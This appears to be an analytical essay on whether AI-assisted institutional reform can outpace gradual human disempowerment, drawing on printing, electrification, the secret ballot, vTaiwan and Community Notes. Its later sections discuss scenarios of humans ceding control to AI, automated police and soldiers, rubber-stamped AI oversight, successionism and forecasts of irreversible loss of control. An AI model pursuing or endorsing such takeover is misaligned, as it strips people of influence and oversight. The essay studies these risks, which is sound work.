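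These cases give little support to the claim that printing caused the wars, since a religious war occurred without printing, and people printed for centuries without having one. The cases fit better with the claim that printing enlarged conflicts that had other causes. Rubin's estimates also fit that claim, because a press made a city more likely to become Protestant, and a war between churches required two rival churches. Even so, harsh religious polemic circulated across Europe, and few countries had civil wars on the French scale. Reform required war in some states, but most city laws did not require it.

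### Hammond's *AI and Leviathan*

Samuel Hammond applied the comparison to AI in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. He expects widely available AI to be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press", which he links to the English Civil War of the 1640s and the rise of the nation-state.

His argument starts from transaction costs, which are the costs of finding people to deal with, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their word. Governments take on many tasks because private agreements would cost too much. In principle, everyone who breathes a city's air could negotiate with everyone who pollutes it, but a tax on pollution is easier. If AI makes searching, bargaining and monitoring much cheaper, some of the reasons for present institutions disappear, and people will begin to work around those institutions.

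Hammond illustrates the danger with cheap glasses that let people see through walls and clothing. Buildings and customs designed around ordinary sight would suddenly be unsuitable. People could accept the loss of privacy, rebuild their homes, or ban the glasses and create an authority to inspect everyone's eyewear. An informal agreement not to use them would collapse, because each person would gain by breaking it. AI can already identify people by their walk and work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keyboard. If harmful uses spread faster than defences, frightened citizens may welcome an authority like that. Hammond calls the result an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign. He also fears state collapse, and hopes that democracies can avoid both by changing along with the technology.

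The English example is less secure than the mechanism. Hammond says the war came when printed output was taking off, two centuries after the invention of the press, but over so long a period almost any upheaval would fall close to some milestone in the history of printing. He also dates the collapse of Parliament's controls on the press to 1643, when fighting had already begun. In fact, Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that enforced censorship, in 1641 and brought licensing back in 1643. Pamphlets therefore did flood out before the war, but the quarrel between king and Parliament had opened the way for them, so the influence ran in both directions.

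Two of Hammond's other examples involve no comparable war. In the second essay of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that railways and telegraphs enlarged the federal bureaucracy in the nineteenth-century United States by letting politicians monitor distant officials. Ride-hailing apps, by his account, cut taxis' share of trips in New York from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to private companies. Drivers in many cities resisted, sometimes violently, but much less was at stake than in a fight over a church or a crown. These cases suggest that easier coordination can greatly change institutions without war, at least where existing rulers benefit or have little to lose.

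Critics of tool-driven reform can use Hammond's argument because, by his own account, the modern state emerged through decades of bloodshed. If AI changes as much as printing did in much less time, people may have less opportunity to settle their disputes peacefully. Proponents can use it because the process ended in stronger states, which in Hammond's view made individual rights and the rule of law possible. He also opposes a pause in AI development and says speeding up defensive AI may be the best hope, which is close to Buterin's position. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he said people should by default expect another technological transition to bring institutional change of similar size, though this prediction leaves open how violent the change will be.

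Hammond is describing AI in general, including tools for surveillance, fraud and attack. A system that helps a town council find a compromise is a small part of that, so if the danger comes from AI as a whole, giving up the system would remove very little of the danger.

### What the cost objection would show

Even if AI tools eventually lead to better institutions, the transition might be unacceptable, because the people who suffer during it are often not the people who benefit. A peasant killed in 1525 gained nothing from any later improvement in German law, and a family that starved in the 1630s gained nothing from the Peace of Westphalia. A critic who makes this objection need only argue that the likely deaths and suffering would be too great for even a good result to justify.

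Upheaval might also produce a worse government than the one it replaced. Europe's wars left rulers with larger armies and better tax collection, but those rulers still depended on their subjects as soldiers and taxpayers. A government that came out of an AI-era crisis with automated police and soldiers might not depend on its citizens, so Europe's slow recovery from its wars would be a poor guide to what happens next.

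A failed uprising could be enough to cause this. Luther turned against the peasants in 1525, and the reform movement afterwards relied on princes. In a modern parallel that Hammond gives, China's leaders studied the revolts that the internet had helped to spread in Egypt and Tunisia, then invested more in online surveillance and control. Hammond expects governments that see AI-assisted citizens as a threat to their authority to be tempted to do the same, and they could do it with much stronger tools.

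This objection has force, but anyone making it also has to consider the violence that could come from leaving institutions alone, not just the violence that reform with AI tools could cause. In the third essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished in September 2023, Hammond imagines an American government that barely adapts while AI keeps improving. Lawsuits written by AI overwhelm the courts, tax revenue falls as income moves from workers to owners of capital, and regulators can no longer follow what companies do. Private firms take over security and dispute resolution for those who can pay. By the 2040s the country is a failed state except for scattered self-governing enclaves, and the army spends most of its effort on threats at home.

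The details of this scenario are guesses, but it shows a weakness in any argument that compares reform with the present, since present arrangements may not last. Older history supports the same point, because English, French and Bohemian rebels took up arms without printing presses, against rulers who had refused to change.

If, for example, rebuilding institutions with AI tools carried a 20 percent risk of major violence and leaving them alone carried a 15 percent risk, people would have to weigh the added 5 percentage points against the reduced chance of disempowerment. If leaving institutions alone carried a 25 percent risk, the tools would make violence less likely too. These figures are invented. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk of violence in either case, and the history of printing cannot supply one.

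The result could depend on what the tool helps people do. Pamphlets spread accusations well but did little to help the two sides trust each other's promises. French negotiators repeatedly made peace on terms for Protestant worship, but the fighting resumed each time until 1598. Software that helped enemies draft a settlement and check that the other side was keeping it would address the distrust that pamphlets tended to make worse. But the same language model can also write better accusations, which would repeat what the pamphleteers did.

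Critics can also argue that there are options besides reform with AI tools and doing nothing. Many want to slow AI down, which could reduce the upheaval that Hammond expects from the technology and leave more time for reforms that people can accept without fighting. His scenario of an unreformed government assumes that AI keeps advancing, so it doesn't count against a slowdown that works. Proponents of reform with AI tools would have to show that a slowdown is unlikely to hold, or that enforcing one would require a state with the kind of inspection powers that Hammond fears.

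## Why some institutions change faster than others

The delay objection depends on printing being typical of how tools change institutions, but printing is only one case. Some tools and designs have spread much faster, while others took decades even though no law or church blocked them. Much of the difference depends on what kind of institution had to change.

### Norms, formal rules, contracts and prices

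*The New Institutional Economics* (Williamson, 2000) distinguishes four levels of institutions, each of which constrains the one below it. Renting a flat involves all four. The top level is customs and norms, such as the belief that people should keep their promises, which change over centuries or millennia. The second is formal rules, including constitutions, property rights and eviction law, where major changes usually take decades or centuries. The third is governance arrangements, such as the lease between a landlord and a tenant, which people reconsider every one to ten years. The fourth is everyday allocation, meaning prices and quantities, such as this month's rent for an empty flat, which adjust more or less continuously.

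These time scales are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Williamson admits that economists are "still very ignorant about institutions". He also makes an exception for formal rules, which can change faster when a civil war, an occupation, a foreign threat, a coup or a financial crisis creates an opportunity for broad reform. Such opportunities are rare, and reformers often fail to use them well, partly because they understand so little about what they are designing.

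Roland, in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* (2004), sorts institutions by how they change. Political institutions such as electoral rules can change almost overnight because somebody has the authority to change them. Norms usually change slowly and continuously, since nobody can decide what a society values, although tolerance of smoking fell quickly. Legal systems are in between, because a legislature can replace a statute in a day, but the new statute works only if people accept it and expect others to obey it. Roland compares norms to the pressure that builds along a fault, and political institutions to the landscape that an earthquake suddenly reshapes.

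Williamson's "decades or centuries" is compatible with Roland's "almost overnight" because Williamson is describing how often major changes in the rules come along, and Roland how quickly one can happen once it starts. Reformers might wait sixty years for a political opening and then rewrite their country's constitution in six months. AI could help a great deal with the rewriting but do little to shorten the wait.

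The effects of printing that can be dated most precisely, the church ordinances and the Statute of Anne, were formal rules. The trust in printed books that Johns describes is closer to a norm. Printing is therefore a reasonable guide to how long laws and beliefs take to change, but a poor guide to how long contracts and prices take.

### Electric motors in factories

Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling it (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* imply that electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 55 percent in 1919. The share was nearly 80 percent by 1929 (David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Motors took about 35 years to supply half of factory power,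 even though each owner could decide alone and no legislature had to approve.

Buildings and machinery caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave one to each machine. They could lay out a single-storey factory in the order work moved through it only after that last change.

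Factories usually needed a new building to take full advantage of electric power, and David and Wright attribute the slow adoption largely to the cost of replacing plants that were still profitable. Politics mattered too, because cheap power depended on regional networks, which companies could build only after they escaped regulation by town governments. When manufacturers built new plants in the 1920s, their productivity grew by more than 5 percent a year, after three decades of growth below 1 percent a year.

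Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, gives a similar explanation in Roots of Progress (2024) and guesses that the transition to AI will take decades. Some of his reasons are out of date. For example, he wrote that AI had little ability to plan, but AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own. His point about redesign still applies. A ministry that gives its clerks AI assistants but keeps all its old forms and hearings is like a factory that bought one large electric motor but kept the shafts.

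Offices can install software without remodeling, so the delay in adopting electric power is probably too long an estimate for AI. David (1990) noted that organizations were adopting computers faster than they had adopted electric power at a comparable stage, though only about 10 percent of the world's businesses used computers at the time.

### The secret ballot

The secret ballot was a change in formal rules, and one colony adopted it within months of seeing a workable design. British radicals had campaigned for secret voting since the 1830s, but nobody had a good plan for it, as Hirst explains in *Making Voting Secret*. Voters wrote a candidate's name and their own on any piece of paper, and without the voters' names, anybody could slip extra papers into the box.

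Victoria, then a British colony in Australia, had debated the secret ballot for six years when the lawyer Henry Chapman proposed an official ballot paper. The government would print all the candidates' names on one sheet, and an official would hand each voter a signed copy. The plan first came before Victoria's Legislative Council on 23 January 1856. Members added private compartments and other details, and the law received assent on 19 March, according to Documenting Democracy's *Electoral Act 1856 (Vic)*. Voters used the new ballot that August and September. South Australia dropped its own plan in favour of Chapman's within a month of his proposal.

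Other places took much longer to copy it. Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872. Massachusetts passed a law in 1888 that became a model for other states, according to the Commonwealth Museum's *Australian Rules*. The University of Virginia's *Secret Ballot* reports that 38 states had the system by 1900. The United States took 32 years to get its first statewide law, and most of the other states followed within the next 12 years.

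Victoria adopted the secret ballot easily, partly because the reform took little power from anybody. Hirst points out that landlords and employers there rarely intimidated voters, and some conservatives expected secrecy to help ordinary people defy radical neighbours. After the first election, opponents quickly announced that they had changed their minds. American reformers, by contrast, wanted to weaken the party machines that printed their own ballots.

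The printed ballot's effects also differed from place to place. In Victoria, an official would mark the ballot for a voter who could not read, but several Southern U.S. states used it as a literacy test, which kept many Black citizens from voting.

### The international bodies of 1944 to 1949

British and American officials, led by John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White, began drafting plans for a post-war currency system in 1941 and 1942. At Bretton Woods in July 1944, delegates from 44 countries agreed to create the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The United Nations Charter took effect in October 1945, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in January 1948, and the treaty that created NATO in August 1949. The IMF began operating in 1947, about six years after the first drafts. The safety critics Buterin answered think about the same amount of time remains before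 superintelligence. But it took a war that killed at least 60 million people to make governments so willing to agree.

Even then, the IMF did not work as its designers intended until the main Western European currencies became convertible at the end of 1958. A planned International Trade Organization never opened because the United States Congress would not approve its charter. The tariff agreement, which governments meant as a stopgap, served in its place until 1995. The League of Nations also followed a world war but failed to prevent the next one, which supports Williamson's warning about what reformers do with such openings.

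Governments created the post-war bodies without any new tool. The bodies are evidence of how quickly governments can act on a design, but we can learn little from them about what a better means of negotiating would add.

### vTaiwan and Pol.is

In March 2014 students occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China that the government was pushing through without proper review. That December a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked a community of civic programmers called g0v to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) describes the result, which combined online consultation with public meetings. Its first test, in August 2015, was on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*.

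The online part used Pol.is, where people post short statements and mark other people's statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass", but cannot reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that opposing groups both accept. In the Uber case, about 900 people cast more than 30,000 votes in a month, according to the South Korean article *조롱만 하는 SNS?* (Pressian, 2026). One statement, that the government should use the occasion to improve the taxi industry, won 95 percent agreement. Uber, taxi drivers and three ministries then met in public, and the transport ministry promised to change its rules.

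The agreement did not last. In 2016 a new law raised the fines on Uber drivers, and the company withdrew from Taiwan. It later returned through partnerships with car-rental firms. A new government took office that year and withdrew all pending bills, including those from vTaiwan. Ministries had to answer participants' questions within a week and explain any refusal to act, but they never had to adopt a result. In 2019 an attempt to hold the government accountable for vTaiwan's decisions failed. Pressian reported that by 2026 vTaiwan was no longer working with the government.

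Participedia gives a much more favorable account, reporting that the government carried out more than 80 percent of vTaiwan's proposals. This may include guidelines and decisions by ministries as well as laws, and Participedia also mentions complaints about withdrawn legislation. The figure does not show that vTaiwan gained a lasting place in lawmaking. The mailing list had 200,000 names by 2020, but five to seven active volunteers were running the project in 2025, with about 50 participants at each event, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. They still have some influence, as Taiwan's human rights commission used some of their feedback in its recommendations on a draft AI law.

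Join, the government's own petition site, opened in 2015 and has lasted better. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*, agencies must give a reasoned reply to any proposal with 5,000 supporters. A group that wanted easier access to menstrual cups gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved its proposal in March 2017. This duty to reply is much weaker than a duty to adopt proposals, but it does not depend on volunteers finding a sympathetic minister.

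### Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add context to misleading posts. Twitter began a small trial in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, showed notes to all American users in October 2022, and extended them worldwide that December.

Users propose notes and rate one another's, but a simple majority does not decide which notes appear. The basic model predicts each rating as

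average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning).

The software estimates all these quantities from the ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the last term can account for their approval, and the estimated helpfulness stays low. If people with opposite leanings both like it, the last term cannot explain both sets of ratings, because it is positive for one group and negative for the other, so the model has to raise the note's estimated helpfulness. A note normally appears once its estimated helpfulness passes about 0.4.

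Other companies copied the idea within a few years. YouTube began testing notes in 2024. In January 2025 Meta announced that notes would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States, and it started with the algorithm X had published. That July, TikTok introduced a version, and X began letting AI systems propose notes while people continued to rate them.

Community Notes fits the definition of an institution, but its power is narrow. A post stays up after it gets a note, and most proposed notes never win raters' approval. The company can also change the rules or close the system without asking the raters.

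### Copying, crisis and binding power

| Case | Tool or design available | First adoption | General adoption | Binding force | Upheaval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in US factories | 1882 | 1883 | Over half of power by 1919 | Owners' own decisions | None comparable to war |
| Secret ballot | January 1856 | Victoria, 1856 | Britain 1872; 38 US states by 1900 | Law | Little |
| Post-war bodies | First drafts, 1941–42 | 1944–45 | 1945–49 | Treaties, often hard to enforce | World war beforehand |
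| vTaiwan and Pol.is | Early 2010s | 2015 | None; about 30 issues | None | Occupation of parliament beforehand |
| Community Notes | 2021 | US users, 2022 | Worldwide on X 2022; rivals 2024–25 | Company rules | None |

Institutions can copy a proven design very quickly, as South Australia and Meta did. But Americans could have read about the Australian ballot at any time in the 32 years before Massachusetts adopted it. Reformers with a working design don't have to invent one, but they still need a majority that wants it. Other states could copy Massachusetts without waiting for Congress, and Roland thinks federal systems encourage this kind of experiment.

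Roland is more doubtful about copying institutions from one society to another. European institutions worked in colonies where settlers brought their own culture, but British institutions did much less for India, where the caste system was deeply rooted. He prefers local trials, such as those China ran in several provinces before it broke up collective farms.

Crisis clearly sped up the creation of the post-war bodies, and the occupation of parliament gave g0v its opportunity in Taiwan. But a crisis is neither enough for successful reform nor always necessary, since the same kind of crisis produced the League of Nations, which failed, and Victoria and Massachusetts reformed their ballots without one. Relying on a crisis is a particular problem for gradual disempowerment, because a slow fall in the share of taxes that comes from wages might never give legislators a reason to put other business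 aside. Mass unemployment could give them one if it came quickly enough.

The two digital cases were fast and had little or no public authority behind them. Ministries could join vTaiwan readily partly because joining committed them to little. If the Uber consultation had bound the transport ministry from the start, its officials would have had more reason to delay it. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the secret ballot shows that a reform can be quick, peaceful and binding.

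### How the choice of examples affects the answer

Both sides can pick cases that suit them. Printing is famous partly because its effects continued for centuries, so a critic can always measure its lag up to some late effect. A proponent can choose Community Notes, which never needed a parliament's approval. Recent tools also look quick because their slower effects have not had time to appear. A tool introduced in 2015, for example, cannot yet show a lag of fifty years.

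Failed reforms tend to be missing from both lists. The International Trade Organization never opened, so an average of the delays of successful bodies excludes it and is too short.

One way to reduce this bias is to take a list of reforms that campaigners wrote before anybody knew the outcome, and to follow every item on it. The People's Charter of 1838, the programme of a British working-class movement, made six demands, one of which was the secret ballot. The other results are also easy to date:

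| Demand of 1838 | Year Parliament met it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No property qualification for members | 1858 | 20 years |
| Secret ballot | 1872 | 34 years |
| Constituencies of roughly equal size | 1885 | 47 years |
| Pay for members | 1911 | 73 years |
| Votes for nearly all men | 1918 | 80 years |
| Annual parliaments | Never | No end |

The median delay of the five successes is 47 years, and including the failure raises it to 60. None of the five successes required a civil war, although soldiers killed about 20 Chartists at Newport in 1839 and the wider vote came at the end of a world war.

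The Charter is one list from one country, and no new tool prompted its demands. It also leans towards difficult reforms, because the Chartists wanted power for people who had little of it, but this makes it a fairly close match for the reforms that would protect people from disempowerment. It suggests that reforms that shift power are commonly delayed by several decades, even in a country with a working parliament, so critics can make their point without using printing as an example.

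### Which institutions would have to change

AI tools could probably improve contracts and prices quickly. Software that negotiates leases or wages could spread within the one to ten years that Williamson gives for governance arrangements to change. But gradual disempowerment would weaken people's bargaining position even if every negotiation were fair, because better software cannot get much for a worker whose labour nobody needs.

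Keeping people influential would therefore probably require formal rules about who owns or taxes the profits of AI, who commands automated police, and what a court can order a government to do. Parliaments could pass some of these as ordinary laws and copy them from one another, as American states copied the secret ballot. But opposition would be much stronger than it was in Victoria, because these rules would take money or control from people who would have to consent to them.

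Constitutional rules are even harder to change. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. The most recent amendment took effect in 1992, more than 200 years after Congress proposed it.

Norms also matter, since a constitution offers little protection if officials ignore court orders or a president who loses an election refuses to leave. A legislature cannot create these norms simply by passing a law. *Theoretical Underpinnings*, a chapter on institutional change, argues that reforms can shift norms indirectly, for example by speeding up economic growth, but this too may be gradual.

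Slow change also has an advantage, because established democracies already have many of the norms they would need, and preserving a norm is usually easier than creating one. The objection is much stronger where the norm does not yet exist. For example, no large society has had to settle what a government owes to citizens whose work and military service it no longer needs. Welfare states are a partial precedent, but the people who won them could still strike, and their governments still needed them as soldiers.

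## When disempowerment would become hard to reverse

Parliament took up to 80 years to meet the Chartists' demands, but British employers and the army needed working men throughout that time, so campaigners who failed in one decade could try again in the next. The third premise of the delay objection is that AI will soon take away people's ability to try again.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Swiss women could not vote in national elections before 1971, but they could organize, work and persuade, and in a referendum that year male voters gave them the vote. A country's disempowerment becomes permanent only when routes like that one close, and its parliament might still meet afterwards.

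Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several measures, including AI's share of economic output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. They do not say which values would be dangerous, and they list tipping points among the questions for further research. Anyone who names a point of no return is therefore judging when a particular remedy would stop working.

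### Governments that live on AI profits

A government that supported displaced workers out of AI profits would no longer depend on them for revenue. In the discussion below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, one participant wrote that somebody who loses their savings can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Citizens who lived on state payments would be in the pensioner's position, with no work to withhold if a legislature cut the payments.

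*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such citizens with those of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most people in those states live in abject poverty. The poverty claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, but the comparison works better without it, because many Saudis live comfortably and still have almost no say in who governs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, and reserve absolute disempowerment for cases where people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

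A fall in the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages would be only an early warning, since Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil revenue. Disempowerment would have reached the point of no return if a government could cut support for most of its people and withstand a long general strike without harm to its revenue or its hold on office.

Some people who accept the paper's conclusion doubt that taxes matter so much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz alludes to Mitt Romney's 2012 remark about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no income tax but could still vote. He thinks ordinary people's leverage comes mostly from their ability to refuse to work or to rebel.

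### Automated police and soldiers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that stayed under their owners' control would not refuse such an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these systems also would not take bribes or build a rival centre of power, which gives rulers a reason to prefer them to people. Governments that fear foreign armies have another reason to prefer them.

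Disempowerment would become hard to reverse once a government could suppress mass protest in its own capital even if nearly all the people who run and supply its forces stopped work. Military drones still depend on mechanics, operators and factory workers, and any of these groups can refuse to cooperate. Military budgets, staffing and exercises would give some warning that a government was coming to need fewer of these people, though armies keep much of this information secret.

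A government could automate its riot police within a few years, faster than the change in taxes and while most citizens still had jobs. From then on, strikes and elections would matter only as long as whoever controlled the machines respected them. Who controls the machines therefore matters as much as how many there are. If the machines reliably stopped when an independent court ordered them to, citizens would still have a remedy.

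### Laws that people cannot follow

Politicians may come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the law would then become too complex for citizens to use without AI, and that officials would need more AI to review automated decisions.

Complexity alone is a weak reason to expect a permanent loss of influence. Most people can't read a tax code now, so they hire accountants and lawyers. Davidson thinks many problems of oversight could go away if everybody had an AI that represented their political interests. A legislature could also have AI rewrite the law in plainer language.

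One of the paper's authors replied that it matters whom the government's AI serves. If it serves the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves a particular president, the country is moving toward a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why ministers who saw this coming would not simply change the AI's goals.

A legislature can test whether disempowerment is still reversible. It could repeal a rule that automated systems apply, then check a year later whether decisions had changed. If officials could not find where the rule operated, or could not switch the system off because nobody remembered how to do the work by hand, the repeal would have had no effect. If this happened repeatedly on matters the government cared about, the country would have passed the point of no return for that part of the state.

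### Pressure between the economy, the state and culture

People usually expect one part of society to correct another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that one part can also harm another through the same connections. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes, and AI companies might do the same with far larger profits and more persuasive tools. Correcting a problem in one part of society can also shift it to another. If voters asked the state to control AI-made propaganda, officials would gain power over what voters hear at a time when those officials needed voters less.

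Tobacco also gives some reason for optimism, because many governments eventually restricted smoking even though the companies delayed regulation for a long time. Doctors, voters and civil servants pushed for those restrictions, but in the case of AI, these groups might lose their influence during a similar delay.

If several governments in a row won office by promising to restrict AI and then dropped the promise under the same pressure from companies or foreign rivals, that would be a sign that the process had gone too far. This pattern would take three or four elections to observe, so it would be a poor early warning. Opinion surveys might show a different failure sooner, in which people no longer want their influence back and so would not use the remedies they still have. Davidson, for example, imagines a future in which many people adopt successionism, the belief that AI may rightly take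 humanity's place.

### Davidson's case for responding later

Davidson thinks people can respond to these problems as they emerge. In a sudden AI takeover, or a coup by people who control AI, the danger may become obvious only when it is too late, and powerful opponents would be working to defeat any response. Gradual disempowerment would give people more time. After watching its early stages, they would understand it much better than they do now, and they would have stronger AI to help them. If everyone were losing influence, they would all have a reason to stop it. He concludes that most of the work can wait.

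Disempowerment would become hard to reverse mainly because governments would lose the capacity to respond. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes governments that spend their money and their best analysts on one visible crisis after another. The people who could plan further ahead leave, and anyone who wants to rebuild their offices has to compete for funds with AI systems that look cheaper. Once capacity falls below a certain threshold, no government that responded to ordinary incentives would pay to rebuild it.

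*The enrichment paradox* (2026) applies a similar idea to skills. In its model, people relearn a skill slowly if they have little of it left. As an invented example, suppose an office can add 10 percent a year to whatever expertise remains. If it has kept half of its expertise, it recovers fully in about 7 years, but if it has kept only 1 percent, it needs about 48. Recovery is much slower in the paper's model, where a decade of delegation takes centuries of practice to undo. That result depends on assuming that people with almost no skill learn almost nothing each year, which is doubtful if they have books, foreign experts or AI tutors.

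In the discussion of Davidson's critique, a co-author of the paper cited the decline of the English monarchy to show how formal power can become empty. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no real say in how the government spends it. Another participant objected that kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. This supports Davidson in one respect, because the kings could see what was happening and resisted it. But they still lost their power, despite having generations to respond and strong motives to do so.

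Davidson is more persuasive about leaders. He expects a few dozen people to control the leading states and AI companies, and he argues that with truthful AI advisers they would foresee their own loss of power and could agree to prevent it. He also gives the counterarguments that the group might number in the hundreds, that rivals might be unable to verify each other's AI systems, and that people who expected to stay comfortable might convince themselves that nothing was wrong.

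Even if the people at the top protected themselves, they might not protect anyone else. Davidson accepts that a small elite could keep its influence while most people lost theirs, and classes this as concentration of power. That classification makes little difference to a citizen who wants to reform a court or a parliament, because the people best placed to respond would be those who had gained from the change.

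Davidson's reply works best for taxes and laws, where statistics and court cases would reveal the trend and a legislature could still act on it. It works badly for automated force, because people who saw it coming and did nothing could not undo it later by voting or striking. In that respect, an automated army resembles the coups that he considers urgent. Kulveit and colleagues also have the better explanation of why a society might ignore clear warnings, which is that companies profiting from AI could spend money persuading voters and officials.

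### Forecasts of when control would pass

In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50 percent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 80 percent of that risk, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. His forecast covers only a loss of control that ends in extinction, so the chance that people lose influence but survive would be additional.

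Mowshowitz quotes a shorter estimate from early 2025 by David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control in 1 to 5 years and extinction in 10 to 20. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggested gradual disempowerment could happen over 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He thinks it may even have passed already, because humanity may have no way out that it is "plausibly willing to take". This is a looser standard than having no way out at all, since people can become willing.

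Sahoo's simulation gives longer times. It assumes a world that already has AGI, and human capacity to govern falls below the threshold after 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. These numbers come from equations, not from observations of governments, and the other forecasts are personal judgements. They also depend on how quickly AI improves.

If Critch's dates are right, reformers at the end of 2026 have about 3 to 13 years. Victoria adopted the secret ballot in less than 13 years, and Wittenberg passed its ordinance five years after Luther's theses. But the quickest of the Chartists' reforms took 20 years. So on Critch's forecast, the third premise holds for most reforms that shift power, but not all of them.

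### The fall in the American labour share

One possible early sign is that American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income the US economy generates, in the third quarter of 2026. That year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

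The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts this measure at 53.0 percent for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau had earlier announced 52.8 percent for the second quarter, so it has presumably revised that number upwards.

Both measures count against the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour's share of American output had been stable at around 60 percent for more than a century. They also show that the decline started long before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports a share of 66.2 percent in late 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So at least 9 of the roughly 13 points lost since 1960 were gone by about 2010. Economists blame cheaper computing,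 imports, weaker unions and the rise of very large companies.

AI may have contributed to the recent part of the fall. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, suggests that AI can do some of the work of highly paid employees, who then accept lower salaries. The AI boom has also raised the profits of technology companies, which employ few people. Google's parent company earned about six times as much as Walmart in 2025 with less than a tenth of the staff.

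None of this measures political influence. In 1960, when workers' share was near its peak, most Black adults in the American South were not registered to vote. In November 2026, with the share at a record low, anger about living costs helped the Democrats make large gains in the midterm elections. Voters could still punish a government for their economic situation. Jason Draho, an investment strategist at UBS, expects politics to limit how much further the share can fall.

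The figure also has technical problems. It counts a chief executive's salary as labour income but treats many law partners' earnings as profit, and it leaves out what workers receive from shares in their retirement accounts. The proportion of tax revenue that depends on people working would be a more useful measure of who funds the state. A fall in the labour share would reduce that proportion over time, but a legislature can offset this by changing tax rates.

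### Oversight rules and AI taxes

Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind others.

Mowshowitz explains how an oversight rule could fail even if everyone obeyed it. The human overseer knows that the AI makes better decisions and that every objection slows the work down. Overseers who object often risk losing their jobs, so most will learn to approve. Some people would also let AI systems act in their names where the law did not allow the systems to act alone.

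*Position* argues that legislatures should tax tokens, the small units of text that language models process, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, but a successful token tax would also make the government depend on AI for revenue, which is what removes that incentive. Davidson suggests that the state use AI taxes to give everybody a one-time sum of money, which the law would require them to invest, spending only the returns. Citizens would then have their own income without needing the legislature to renew it each year. They would still need courts to protect their property, so the plan would reduce their dependence on the state but not end it.

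A stopgap can be worth having even if it eventually fails. A reform that takes nine years will miss a six-year window, but it would finish in time if an oversight rule delayed the point of no return by four years. In Sahoo's simulation, standard safeguards such as a right to contest automated decisions delay the threshold from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. Sahoo regards this as a failure because the endpoint stays the same, but the extra ten years or more could give reformers enough time to build something more durable.

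### The dispute over slowing AI down

Mowshowitz argues that stopping companies from developing more capable AI would be easier than controlling how everyone uses it afterwards. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in AI development in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

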